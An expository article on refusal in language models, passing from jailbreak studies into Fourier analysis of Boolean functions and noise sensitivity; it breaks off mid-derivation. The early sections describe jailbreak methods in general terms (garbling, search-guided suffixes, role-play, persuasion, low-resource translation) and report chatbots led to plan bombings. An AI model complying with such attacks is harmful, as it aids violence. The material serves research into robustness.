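# Noise stability and the fragility of refusal in language models under jailbreaks

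## Refusal, jailbreaks and the argument from noise sensitivity

A large language model writes text one small piece (a token) at a time, choosing each token by how likely it is to follow the text so far. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat services built on such models. Their developers train the models to answer most requests and to decline some, such as requests for help building a weapon. A response that declines a request is called a refusal. Users have found that they can often get an answer to a declined request by rewording or garbling it in the right way, and an alteration that works is called a jailbreak.

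There is no settled explanation for why refusal fails so easily. One candidate comes from the Fourier analysis of Boolean functions, which studies rules that take a list of yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. According to this explanation, refusal is fragile because a model refuses only when a prompt meets many conditions at once, and a little noise in the inputs can easily change the output of such a rule.

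### Refusal training and attack success

Refusal training starts with a model that can already write. Developers first show it examples of good responses, including refusals. Then, in a stage called reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses and developers reward the right ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI traditionally trained models to treat the safety of a prompt as a binary decision, fully answering safe prompts and refusing unsafe ones. In one failure the paper describes, OpenAI's o3 model answered a prompt that read like an engineering exercise but refused a more bluntly worded prompt asking for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance.

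OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so the model can do well by giving the harmless part of an answer and withholding the rest. "Refuse or answer" therefore describes newer models less accurately than older ones.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a jailbreak formally. An attacker takes a harmful prompt $P$ that the model would normally refuse, applies a transformation $T$, and sends $T(P)$. A judge then decides whether the response fulfils the intent of $P$. The judge never sees $T(P)$, because the transformation may have changed the wording too much for a fair comparison.

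The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it as

$$\text{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right],$$

where $q_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ requests, $y_{it}$ is the model's response on try $t$, $K$ is the number of tries allowed, and $J$ equals 1 when the judge counts the response as a success. Both subscripts matter a great deal. If each try works with probability 1%, independently of the others, then 90 tries succeed with probability $1 - 0.99^{90}$, about 60%, and the attack itself is no better than before. The judge can matter even more. Translating requests into languages with little training data "succeeded" in 144 of 150 cases when the judge only looked for the absence of stock refusal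 phrases, and in 4 of 150 when a language model graded whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the three models tested, 31 of the 50 final responses had simply translated the request back into English.

So any success rate should be reported with the judge used and the number of tries allowed. Jailbreaks are still plentiful by stricter standards, but their number varies widely between models. Davies (2025) said in *State of Jailbreaks* that a team at the UK AI Security Institute had broken every model it tried, but that the time needed rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues randomly combined known techniques into 1,000 jailbreaks in July 2026 and counted those that worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous domain. They found 63 against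 Grok 4.5, 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They did not test attacks that adapt to the live model. According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), investigators at the US Government Accountability Office tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in May and needed less than half a day to get popular chatbots to plan bombings and attacks on the power grid.

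### Three kinds of change to a prompt

As a harmless example, suppose developers have taught a model never to give away the ending of a certain mystery novel, and a user types, "Tell me who the murderer is in the novel."

A random change swaps or replaces letters in the prompt by chance, without using any information about the model. The result might be "Tell me who teh murdQrer is in the novel."

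A change chosen by search is guided by the model's behaviour. The user might add a few meaningless filler words after the question, try many versions, and keep whichever makes a refusal slightly less likely, until the prompt reads "Tell me who the murderer is in the novel lamp seven blue". Timm and colleagues count a method as a search if it queries the target model repeatedly and adapts to its responses. They do not count a rewrite by another language model that never sees those responses.

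Semantic rewriting keeps the prompt fluent but changes its framing, as in "I teach a course on detective fiction and need a summary of the last chapter." Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, call a jailbreak semantic if it reads as ordinary text and contains no short run of tokens whose removal would neutralise it. This category includes role-play, hypothetical scenarios and persuasion tactics that work on people. Wharton School research described in Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* suggests that models may be open to many of the same tactics.

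Real attacks often mix random noise, semantic rewriting and search. An attacker who randomly garbles a prompt a thousand times and keeps the one version that worked combines noise with selection. Other attacks have a second language model rewrite the request fluently, read the target's reply and try again, which is semantic rewriting guided by search. The distinction still matters because the mathematics of noise describes a single random change and doesn't directly apply to an attacker who chooses which change to use.

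### Refusal as a function of yes-or-no features

To use that mathematics, we can describe a prompt by $n$ yes-or-no features. Let $x_i = 1$ if the prompt has feature $i$ and $x_i = 0$ otherwise. The refusal function $f$ takes the list $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns 1 for "refuse" or 0 for "answer".

In the example, let $x_1$ record that the prompt asks for a disclosure, $x_2$ that it concerns this novel, and $x_3$ that it concerns the murderer. A model that refuses only when all three hold computes

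$$f(x) = x_1 x_2 x_3 .$$

This is a conjunction of order 3, so the model answers if any one feature is missing, as it should for a question about the murderer in some other book. But it also answers if an attacker hides one feature from it while keeping the meaning of the request.

The modeller can choose as features the words in the prompt, which an experimenter can delete one at a time, or concepts represented inside the model, such as "this is about violence". The choice changes what noise means, since altering one word may shift several internal concepts or none. Evidence suggests that a list of alarming words would be a poor description. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), removing trigger words from harmful prompts left a Qwen model's refusal rate at 100% and lowered SmolLM2's only from 66% to 59%. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)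 reports that suppressing internal features that respond to harm also suppressed a separate set of features that drive refusal. Concepts therefore look like the better inputs for $f$, but nobody can flip a concept as cleanly as a word.

A second decision is which prompts count as typical. Textbook noise sensitivity is an average over random inputs in which each feature is present with probability one half, independently of the rest. Real prompts are not distributed this way. Ordinary chat traffic consists mostly of harmless requests, whereas attack success rates are measured on collections of harmful ones. An average over all inputs is a different quantity from an average over the inputs that the model refuses, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

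A model may refuse a harmful prompt on one attempt and answer it on another. Language models normally choose tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of modest size under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts were unstable, meaning they received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, where chance should play no part, 5% to 12% were unstable, partly because of tiny numerical differences in the hardware and partly because of inconsistent judging. The unstable prompts were concentrated in grey areas. For one model, they included 89% of copyright-related prompts but none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

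In their baseline run, Nguyen and colleagues found that none of 50 harmful requests succeeded against Llama 2, an older open model. When they sent each request 100 times with its wording unchanged, half of the requests eventually drew a response that the stricter judge counted as a success. In models that write out their reasoning before answering, that reasoning is another source of variation. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that holding a particular reasoning trace fixed greatly reduced the variation in whether the model refused, so the prompt alone had not determined the outcome.

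One repair is to let $f(x)$ be the probability of refusal, a number between 0 and 1. Another is to take the majority verdict over many samples. A security tester may prefer to count a prompt as answered if any of $K$ samples answers it. These are different functions, and the last will look much more fragile than the majority verdict for the same model.

Partial answers raise a similar problem. The judging rules in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) do not count a response that answers part of a request as a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructs human raters to count a response as a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the core information, so a partial answer could be classed either way. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, use five grades instead, separating successful answers from irrelevant,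 unhelpful and incorrect ones, and argue that coarser schemes substantially overstate attack success. Reducing five grades to a binary label is a modelling decision, and some apparent flips of $f$ will result from the choice of threshold.

### The argument in four premises

With a refusal function in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Refusal depends on a conjunction of many features.
2. Such a function has high Fourier degree.
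3. Functions of high degree are sensitive to noise.
4. Jailbreaks act like noise on those features.

Conclusion: refusal is inherently fragile.

The Fourier degree of a function is roughly the number of inputs in the largest product needed to write the function as a polynomial. Noise sensitivity is the chance that the output changes when each input of a random prompt flips independently with some small probability.

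No single author makes this argument, which is reconstructed from several literatures. The second and third premises come from the theory of Boolean functions. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) applies that theory to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but it studies how simple the learned functions are and how fast training goes, not refusal. The link between attacks and complicated combinations of inputs comes from earlier work on image recognition. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that adversarial changes to a picture mainly disturb high-order interactions, which are effects that depend on many pixels jointly. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) later found that low-order interactions are more stable under small random noise.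 The first premise draws on studies of what happens inside a model when it refuses.

**Premise 1** is attractive because harm usually lies in a combination of parts that are each harmless, such as "murderer", "novel" and "tell me". *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) adds some internal evidence, because it found sets of features in two models whose joint removal turned refusals into answers. The premise would be less plausible if refusal depended on only one or two features, or if features could substitute for one another, and both remain possible. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Arditi and colleagues in which removing a single direction from a model's internal activity suppressed refusal, along with later work that found a more complicated geometry. Prakash and colleagues also found that dormant features became active once others were removed. Such backups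 look more like a logical OR than a conjunction, because a conjunction fails when any one feature is lost.

**Premise 2** is attractive because it is almost evident from the formula for a conjunction of order $k$, the product $x_1 x_2 \cdots x_k$, which contains all $k$ variables. Only a mistake in the algebra could refute it. Experiments on a language model can't do so, but they can show that refusal is not a conjunction, in which case the premise would not apply.

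**Premise 3** is attractive because noise weakens products of many variables more than products of few. If each input flips with probability $\eta$, the part of the function built from products of $k$ variables shrinks by a factor of $(1-2\eta)^k$ (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). This formula codes the inputs as $+1$ and $-1$, which doesn't change the function's degree. With $\eta = 0.05$, the factor is 0.9 for single variables and about 0.35 for products of ten. However, a single high-degree function whose output seldom changes under noise would disprove the premise as a general statement.

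**Premise 4** is attractive because many jailbreaks look like noise, with scrambled letters or strings of gibberish, and some do use random edits. Evidence that successful changes differ systematically from random ones would count against it. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) reports that jailbreak behaviour follows "consistent linguistic and structural patterns rather than random noise". The leaderboard tests suggest something similar. Against Grok 4.5, 385 of 500 combinations assembled by experts were broadly effective, compared with 63 of the 1,000 drawn at random. Even the random draws came from a pool of techniques that people had already found promising, so they were quite different from flipping features blindly.

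The word "inherently" in the conclusion implies that fragility follows from what refusal is, so more training of the same kind would not remove it. If so, the gap in robustness between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 needs an explanation. Davies attributes most gains in robustness to targeted investment, including separate classifiers that monitor the conversation from outside the model. If such classifiers account for the gap, the refusal function of the model differs from that of the whole service, and the argument might hold for the first but not the second.

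Refusal could also be fragile for another reason. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, offer a theory that doesn't use conjunctions or Fourier degree. They treat the input as a point in a continuous space and look for directions in which a small step moves the model towards answering while it still represents the request as harmful. Under their assumptions, removing all such directions competes with preserving the mechanisms that support answers to benign requests. Both theories predict that jailbreaks will exist, so their existence doesn't favour the Boolean argument over this one. Support for the Boolean argument has to come from its separate premises.

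## Fourier degree and noise sensitivity defined

Premises 2 and 3 are statements about Boolean functions, so they can be proved or disproved without experiments on a language model. Premise 3, that functions of high degree are sensitive to noise, is false as worded. A function is sensitive to noise if much of its Fourier weight is on products of many variables, and a function can have a very high degree with little weight on such products.

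### The Fourier expansion

The algebra is tidier if inputs and outputs take the values $+1$ and $-1$ instead of 1 and 0. Let $x_i = +1$ mean that feature $i$ is present and $x_i = -1$ that it is absent, and let $f(x) = +1$ mean "refuse" and $f(x) = -1$ mean "answer". O'Donnell (2014), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, a standard textbook, proves that every function of $n$ such inputs equals exactly one polynomial in which no variable appears squared:

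$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\}} \hat f(S)\, x^S, \qquad x^S = \prod_{i \in S} x_i .$$

This polynomial is the Fourier expansion of $f$. The sum runs over all $2^n$ subsets of the inputs, including the empty set, whose product is 1 by convention. The Fourier coefficient $\hat f(S)$ multiplies the product of the inputs in $S$. Squares never appear because $x_i^2 = 1$.

Each coefficient is an average over all $2^n$ inputs, with every input equally likely:

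$$\hat f(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\, x^S\right].$$

If $S = T$, every variable in the product $x^S x^T$ is squared, so the product is always 1. If the sets differ, at least one variable appears only once, and since it is $+1$ half the time and $-1$ half the time, the product averages to 0. So multiplying $f$ by $x^S$ and averaging removes every term of the expansion except the one for $S$.

The majority of three bits, written $\text{Maj}_3$, returns whichever value occurs at least twice. It is small enough to work out by hand. In the table, $+$ stands for $+1$ and $-$ for $-1$.

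| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | $\text{Maj}_3$ | $\text{Maj}_3 \cdot x_1$ | $\text{Maj}_3 \cdot x_1x_2$ | $\text{Maj}_3 \cdot x_1x_2x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+,+,+$ | $+$ | $+$ | $+$ | $+$ |
| $+,+,-$ | $+$ | $+$ | $+$ | $-$ |
| $+,-,+$ | $+$ | $+$ | $-$ | $-$ |
| $-,+,+$ | $+$ | $-$ | $-$ | $-$ |
| $+,-,-$ | $-$ | $-$ | $+$ | $-$ |
| $-,+,-$ | $-$ | $+$ | $+$ | $-$ |
| $-,-,+$ | $-$ | $+$ | $-$ | $-$ |
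| $-,-,-$ | $-$ | $+$ | $-$ | $+$ |
| Average | $0$ | $\tfrac12$ | $0$ | $-\tfrac12$ |

The three bits play the same role, so $x_2$ and $x_3$ also get the coefficient $\tfrac12$, and the other two pairs get 0. The expansion is

$$\text{Maj}_3(x) = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3 .$$

On the input $+,+,-$, for instance, this gives $\tfrac12(1 + 1 - 1 + 1) = 1$, as it should.

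### Degree, weight and influence

The Fourier degree of $f$ is the size of the largest set $S$ with $\hat f(S) \neq 0$. $\text{Maj}_3$ has degree 3. A function that copies a single input has degree 1, and a constant has degree 0.

Degree ignores the size of the coefficients. A term with coefficient 0.000001 counts as much as a term with coefficient 1. The Fourier weight at level $k$ keeps track of size:

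$$W^k[f] = \sum_{|S| = k} \hat f(S)^2 .$$

For a function with outputs $\pm1$, the weights over all levels add up to 1, by Parseval's theorem. The average of $f(x)^2$ is 1 because $f(x)^2$ is always 1. This average also equals the sum of the squared coefficients, because when we expand the square, all the terms with $S \neq T$ average to 0. $\text{Maj}_3$ has weight $3 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac34$ at level 1 and $\tfrac14$ at level 3. The weight at level 0 is the square of the function's mean, so it is large when the function gives the same output on most inputs.

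The influence of input $i$ is the probability that flipping it changes the output, for a random $x$:

$$\text{Inf}_i[f] = \Pr\left[f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\right],$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with input $i$ flipped. In $\text{Maj}_3$ a bit matters only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so each influence is $\tfrac12$. Total influence $I[f]$ is the sum over all inputs, here $\tfrac32$. It is also the average number of inputs whose flip would change the output.

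Influence has a Fourier formula too. Let $D_i f(x)$ be half the difference between $f$ with $x_i$ set to $+1$ and $f$ with $x_i$ set to $-1$. It equals $\pm 1$ when input $i$ matters and 0 when it doesn't, so the average of its square is the influence. Taking this difference works like differentiating a polynomial: it keeps only the products that contain $x_i$ and strips $x_i$ from them. By Parseval's theorem,

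$$\text{Inf}_i[f] = \sum_{S \ni i} \hat f(S)^2, \qquad I[f] = \sum_{k} k\, W^k[f].$$

The second formula holds because a set of size $k$ contributes to the influence of each of its $k$ members. For $\text{Maj}_3$ it gives $1 \times \tfrac34 + 3 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac32$, which matches the direct count.

Since the weights sum to 1, total influence is a weighted average of the levels and can't exceed the degree. Low degree also limits how many inputs a function can depend on. O'Donnell shows that a function with outputs $\pm1$ and degree $d$ depends on at most $d\,2^{d-1}$ inputs, so a rule that depends on 1,000 features must have degree at least 8.

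### Noise stability as a sum over levels

Take a uniformly random input $x$ and make a noisy copy $y$ by flipping each bit independently with probability $\delta$. The noise sensitivity of $f$ is

$$\text{NS}_\delta[f] = \Pr\left[f(x) \neq f(y)\right].$$

Now let $\rho = 1 - 2\delta$. Each pair of bits $x_i, y_i$ agrees with probability $1-\delta$ and disagrees with probability $\delta$, so the average of $x_i y_i$ is $(1 - \delta) - \delta = \rho$. The noise stability of $f$ is the corresponding average for the outputs:

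$$\text{Stab}_\rho[f] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x) f(y)\right] = 1 - 2\,\text{NS}_\delta[f].$$

The second equality holds because $f(x)f(y)$ is $+1$ when the outputs agree and $-1$ when they don't. Equivalently, noise keeps each bit with probability $\rho$ and otherwise replaces it with a fair coin toss. At $\delta = 0.05$ we have $\rho = 0.9$, so on average noise replaces a tenth of the bits, and half of those keep their old value.

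To connect stability to the Fourier weights, substitute the expansion for both copies of $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(x) f(y)\right] = \sum_{S, T} \hat f(S)\, \hat f(T)\; \mathbb{E}\left[x^S y^T\right].$$

If $S \neq T$, some input belongs to one set and not to the other. It is independent of the other inputs and averages to 0, so the whole term vanishes. If $S = T$, the expectation splits into a product of $|S|$ independent averages, each equal to $\rho$. Grouping the sets by size gives

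$$\text{Stab}_\rho[f] = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \rho^k\, W^k[f], \qquad \text{NS}_\delta[f] = \frac12 \sum_{k=0}^{n} \left(1 - (1 - 2\delta)^k\right) W^k[f].$$

Noise leaves the weight at level 0 unchanged and multiplies the weight at level $k$ by $\rho^k$. For $\text{Maj}_3$ at $\delta = 0.05$, the second formula gives $\tfrac12\left(\tfrac34 \times 0.1 + \tfrac14 \times 0.271\right) \approx 0.071$. Listing the eight inputs and the possible flips by hand gives the same number.

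### An upper bound from the degree

Suppose $f$ has outputs $\pm1$ and degree $d$. Then all its weight sits at levels 0 to $d$. The factor $1 - (1 - 2\delta)^k$ grows with $k$ for $\delta \le \tfrac12$, so noise sensitivity would be largest if all the weight sat at level $d$. Hence

$$\text{NS}_\delta[f] \;\le\; \frac{1 - (1 - 2\delta)^d}{2} \;\le\; d\,\delta .$$

The last step uses Bernoulli's inequality, $(1 - 2\delta)^d \ge 1 - 2d\delta$. Applying it to each Fourier level separately gives the somewhat sharper bound $\text{NS}_\delta[f] \le \delta\, I[f]$. Intuitively, each input flips with probability $\delta$, and the chance that the output changes is at most the sum, over all inputs, of the chance that the input flips and that this flip alone would change the output.

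So a function of low degree is stable under a little noise. Premise 3 depends on a lower bound on noise sensitivity for functions of high degree, and no such bound exists.

### Parity and majority

Four functions at $\delta = 0.05$ show how little the degree alone tells us:

| Function | Degree | Upper bound from the degree | Noise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single bit | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
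| Majority of 3 bits | 3 | 0.136 | 0.071 |
| Parity of 10 bits | 10 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| Majority of 1,001 bits | 1,001 | 0.500 | about 0.144 |

The parity of ten bits is the product $x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$, which is $+1$ when an even number of bits are $-1$. All its weight is at level 10, so it reaches the upper bound. Flipping any one bit changes the output. Premise 3 would be right if it were about parities.

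Majority on an odd number of bits $n$ has an even higher degree, $n$, which is the largest possible. The proof uses $D_n f$ for $f = \text{Maj}_n$. The last bit matters only when the other $n-1$ bits are tied, so $D_n f$ is 1 on ties and 0 otherwise. The coefficient of $f$ on the product of all $n$ bits equals the coefficient of $D_n f$ on the product of the first $n-1$. In a tie, exactly $(n-1)/2$ of those bits are $-1$, so their product has the same sign in every tie. The coefficient is therefore plus or minus the probability of a tie, which isn't zero. With 101 bits, the probability of a tie among the other 100 is about 0.08, so the weight at level 101 is only about 0.006.

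Minzer (2021), in *18.218 Topics in Combinatorics Spring 2021*, gives a geometric derivation of majority's stability. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many random bits, divided by $\sqrt n$, behaves like a normally distributed number. The sums for $x$ and for its noisy copy $y$ behave like two such numbers with correlation $\rho$. We can produce a pair like that by drawing a random point in the plane and measuring how far it lies along each of two directions at an angle of $\arccos\rho$ to each other. The two measurements have opposite signs when the point falls in one of two opposite wedges, which together make up a share $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of the plane. So for large $n$,

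$$\text{NS}_\delta[\text{Maj}_n] \to \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos(1 - 2\delta) \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\sqrt{\delta}.$$

At $\rho = 0.9$ the angle is about 25.8 degrees, and $25.8/180$ is roughly 0.144. *Spectral Concentration and Learning* (Bun, 2022) states that the limit is also an upper bound for every $n$, so majority's noise sensitivity at this noise level never exceeds 0.144, however many bits it has.

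The same formula shows where the weight is. In terms of stability it reads $\text{Stab}_\rho = \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$, and the power series of the arcsine starts

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\rho + \frac{\rho^3}{6} + \frac{3\rho^5}{40} + \cdots\right).$$

Stability is also $\sum_k \rho^k W^k$, so the coefficients of the series are the limiting weights, about 0.64 at level 1, 0.11 at level 3 and 0.05 at level 5. The remaining fifth of the weight is spread thinly over the higher odd levels.

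Total influence is misleading here too. For majority it grows like $0.8\sqrt n$, so at 10,001 bits it is about 80, and the bound $\delta\, I[f]$ gives 4, which is useless as a bound on a probability. In *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions And Applications to Percolation*, which introduced noise sensitivity as a subject, Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm (2000) point out an apparent paradox about monotone functions, in which turning an input on can never turn the output off. When all inputs have equal influence, such a function is least sensitive to noise when those influences are largest. This happens because the influence of input $i$ on a monotone function equals the coefficient on $x_i$ alone, so large influences put a lot of weight at level 1, where noise has the least effect.

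### Peres's bound for threshold functions

Majority belongs to a large family of stable functions. A threshold function gives each input a number $a_i$, adds up, and compares the total with a cut-off:

$$f(x) = \text{sign}(a_0 + a_1x_1 + \cdots + a_nx_n).$$

A model that added up signs of harm and refused once the total was high enough would compute a threshold function. A conjunction of order $k$ is also a threshold function, since it is true when the number of present features reaches $k$.

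Benjamini and colleagues proved that the noise sensitivity of any threshold function is at most a constant times $\delta^{1/4}$, regardless of the number of inputs or the values of $a_i$. Yuval Peres later improved this to a constant times $\sqrt\delta$, which is the best possible rate because majority attains it. The proof is short given the formulas above.

When $\delta = 1/m$ for a whole number $m$, we can produce the same noise as before by assigning each of the $n$ inputs independently at random to one of $m$ groups, then picking one group at random and flipping every input in it. This works because each input is in the chosen group with probability $1/m$, independently of the others. We then fix the grouping and the random starting values of the inputs, and let $\pm1$ variables $w_1, \dots, w_m$ record whether each group is in its starting state or flipped. The function $f$ becomes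 another threshold function, $g$, of these variables. The probability that flipping a random group changes the output is the average influence of the variables in $g$, which is $I[g]/m$.

In a threshold function each variable can push the output in only one direction. As in the monotone case, its influence is then the absolute value of its own coefficient, $|\hat g(\{j\})|$. The squares of these $m$ coefficients sum to at most 1, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits their sum to $\sqrt m$. Therefore

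$$\text{NS}_{1/m}[f] \le \frac{\sqrt m}{m} = \sqrt{\frac1m} = \sqrt\delta .$$

The constant is slightly larger for values of $\delta$ between these fractions. At $\delta = 0.05$ we have $m = 20$, and no threshold function has noise sensitivity above 0.224, even one with a million inputs and degree one million.

Majority refutes premise 3 in its general form, and Peres's bound shows that it isn't an isolated case. But Benjamini and colleagues describe the stability of majority and of single-bit functions as atypical, and sensitive functions also arise naturally. In their main example, each edge of a large square grid is kept with probability one half, and the function records whether an unbroken path still joins the left side to the right. If the grid is large enough, a noisy copy with even a small fixed percentage of errors gives almost no help in predicting the answer. Like majority, this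 function is monotone and reads all its inputs, but unlike majority's, its weight moves to higher and higher levels as the grid grows.

### What stability implies about weight

The link between weight and noise does hold in reverse: a very stable function must have most of its weight at low levels. Suppose the stability of $f$ at some $\rho$ between 0 and 1 falls short of its maximum by at most a fraction $s$. For outputs of $\pm1$ this means $\text{Stab}_\rho[f] \ge 1 - s$. Let $W^{\ge T}$ be the total weight at level $T$ and above. Weight below level $T$ contributes at most its full amount to the stability, and weight at or above level $T$ contributes at most $\rho^T$ times its amount, so

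$$1 - s \;\le\; \text{Stab}_\rho[f] \;\le\; \left(1 - W^{\ge T}\right) + \rho^T\, W^{\ge T}.$$

Rearranging gives

$$W^{\ge T} \le \frac{s}{1 - \rho^T}.$$

If we want the high-level weight to be at most $\varepsilon$, for some $\varepsilon$ larger than $s$, it is enough that $\rho^T \le 1 - s/\varepsilon$, which means

$$T \ge \frac{\ln(1 - s/\varepsilon)}{\ln\rho}.$$

Both logarithms are negative, so the threshold is positive. Haris and colleagues state this result as a lemma, writing $\delta$ for the shortfall $s$. Their main text gives the threshold as the logarithm of $1 - \delta/\varepsilon$ to the base $1/\rho$, which is negative. Read literally, the lemma would then apply even at $T = 0$ and bound the function's entire weight by $\varepsilon$, which is impossible. They seem to have dropped a minus sign, and the full proof in their appendix reaches the correct threshold.

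With $\rho = 0.9$, $s = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the formula gives $\ln 0.75 / \ln 0.9 \approx 2.73$, so $T = 3$. At most a fifth of the weight lies at level 3 or higher.

These numbers describe a special function, however. The single-bit function is the most stable of all functions that output $+1$ and $-1$ equally often, and its stability at $\rho = 0.9$ is only 0.9. A stability of 0.95 at the same $\rho$ requires at least half the weight to be at level 0, so the function must give the same output on at least 85% of random inputs. A function can therefore have high stability because it almost always gives the same output. One example is a conjunction of ten features, which fires on one random input in 1,024.

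The lemma is also loose. A large majority has a stability of about 0.713 at $\rho = 0.9$, so $s$ is about 0.287. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the threshold is $T = 9$, so the lemma guarantees only that at least half the weight lies below level 9, when almost two thirds of it is at level 1.

The lemma also does not determine a function's degree, since majority is stable and has full degree. Bun proves that the weight above level $d$ equals the smallest average squared error with which a polynomial of degree at most $d$ can approximate $f$. The lemma therefore implies that a stable function is close to a low-degree polynomial, even if its own degree is high.

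Benjamini and colleagues give exact criteria for families of functions with more and more inputs. They call a family noise sensitive if, at any fixed noise level, the noisy input gives almost no information about the output on the original input as the number of inputs grows. This happens exactly when the weight at levels 1 to $k$ tends to zero for every fixed $k$. They call a family uniformly stable if the chance of a changed output goes to zero with the noise, at a rate that is the same for every function in the family. This happens exactly when the weight above level $k$ tends to zero as $k$ grows, uniformly across the family. Neither condition involves degree. Premise 3 would be true if it were restated to mean that functions with most of their weight at high levels are sensitive to noise, but the argument would then need premise 2 to establish that most of refusal's weight is at high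 levels.

### Real-valued inputs

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of real numbers, and can represent concepts more or less strongly. A number such as 0.37 has no opposite to flip to, which Haris and colleagues raise as an objection to total influence. That measure, which earlier work on transformers mostly used under the name "average sensitivity", is defined by flipping one input at a time. Partial derivatives are a substitute when the output is smooth. But a function that returns only "refuse" or "answer" is flat except where it jumps, so its derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

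Noise stability carries over more easily, because it needs only an input and a correlated copy. Let $X$ be a list of $n$ independent standard normal numbers, let $Z$ be another such list, independent of the first, and set

$$Y = \rho X + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\, Z, \qquad \text{Stab}_\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) f(Y)\right].$$

The two coefficients make each entry of $Y$ standard normal again, with correlation $\rho$ to the matching entry of $X$. Hermite polynomials take over the role of the products $x^S$. For one variable the first three are $1$, $x$ and $(x^2 - 1)/\sqrt2$. Powers now count towards the level, since $x^2$ is no longer always 1. For several variables we multiply one-variable polynomials together, and the level $|\alpha|$ is the sum of their degrees. The formula then looks just as it did for bits:

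$$\text{Stab}_\rho(f) = \sum_{\alpha} \rho^{|\alpha|}\, \tilde f(\alpha)^2 ,$$

where $\tilde f(\alpha)$ is the coefficient on the Hermite polynomial with degrees $\alpha = (\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n)$. The lemma about high-level weight carries over with the same proof, except that for outputs other than $\pm1$ we have to measure weight as a share of the average of $f(X)^2$.

One of the simplest parts of a neural network makes a good example. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Haris and colleagues compute its noise stability exactly, and the expansion in powers of $\rho$ begins

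$$\frac{1}{2\pi} + \frac{\rho}{4} + \frac{\rho^2}{4\pi} + \cdots$$

These coefficients are again the weights by level. The total weight is $\tfrac12$, with about 32% at level 0, 50% at level 1, 16% at level 2 and 2% at all higher levels combined. In this sense, a single ReLU is very close to a quadratic polynomial. This doesn't show that a whole network is, because a network composes many ReLUs.

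With real inputs, degree gives no information about how refusal behaves under noise, because every function that sometimes refuses and sometimes answers has infinite degree. A polynomial in real variables changes continuously, so it can't jump from $-1$ to $+1$, and any function that does must have infinitely many terms. This is true even of the sign of a single number, which has stability $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$, the same as a large majority, and nearly two thirds of its weight at level 1.

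The Gaussian formula assumes independent, normally distributed inputs, and real embeddings are neither. For training, Haris and colleagues apply noise to the tokens instead, keeping each one with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ and otherwise replacing it with a random token from the vocabulary. The replacement can be the same as the original token, so a given $\rho$ produces milder noise than in the textbook definition. With a two-token vocabulary, $\rho = 0.9$ would give a flip probability of 0.025 instead of 0.05.

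## Why a conjunction can be stable on average and fragile when it fires

According to premise 1, refusal is a conjunction, so the argument needs premises 2 and 3 only for conjunctions. Premise 2 holds for them, since a conjunction of order $k$ has degree $k$. Premise 3 fails because a conjunction with more features is less sensitive to noise on average. But noise often changes its output on the few inputs where it fires, and an attacker who starts from a refused prompt only cares about those inputs.

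### The noise sensitivity of a conjunction

Let $f$ refuse only when all $k$ features are present. A random input $x$ has all of them with probability $2^{-k}$. If it does, the noisy copy $y$ keeps all of them with probability $(1-\delta)^k$. So the probability that $f$ refuses $x$ and answers $y$ is $2^{-k}\left(1 - (1-\delta)^k\right)$. The opposite change is equally likely, because $x$ is just as much a noisy copy of $y$ as $y$ is of $x$. Adding the two gives

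$$\text{NS}_\delta[\text{AND}_k] = 2^{1-k}\left(1 - (1-\delta)^k\right).$$

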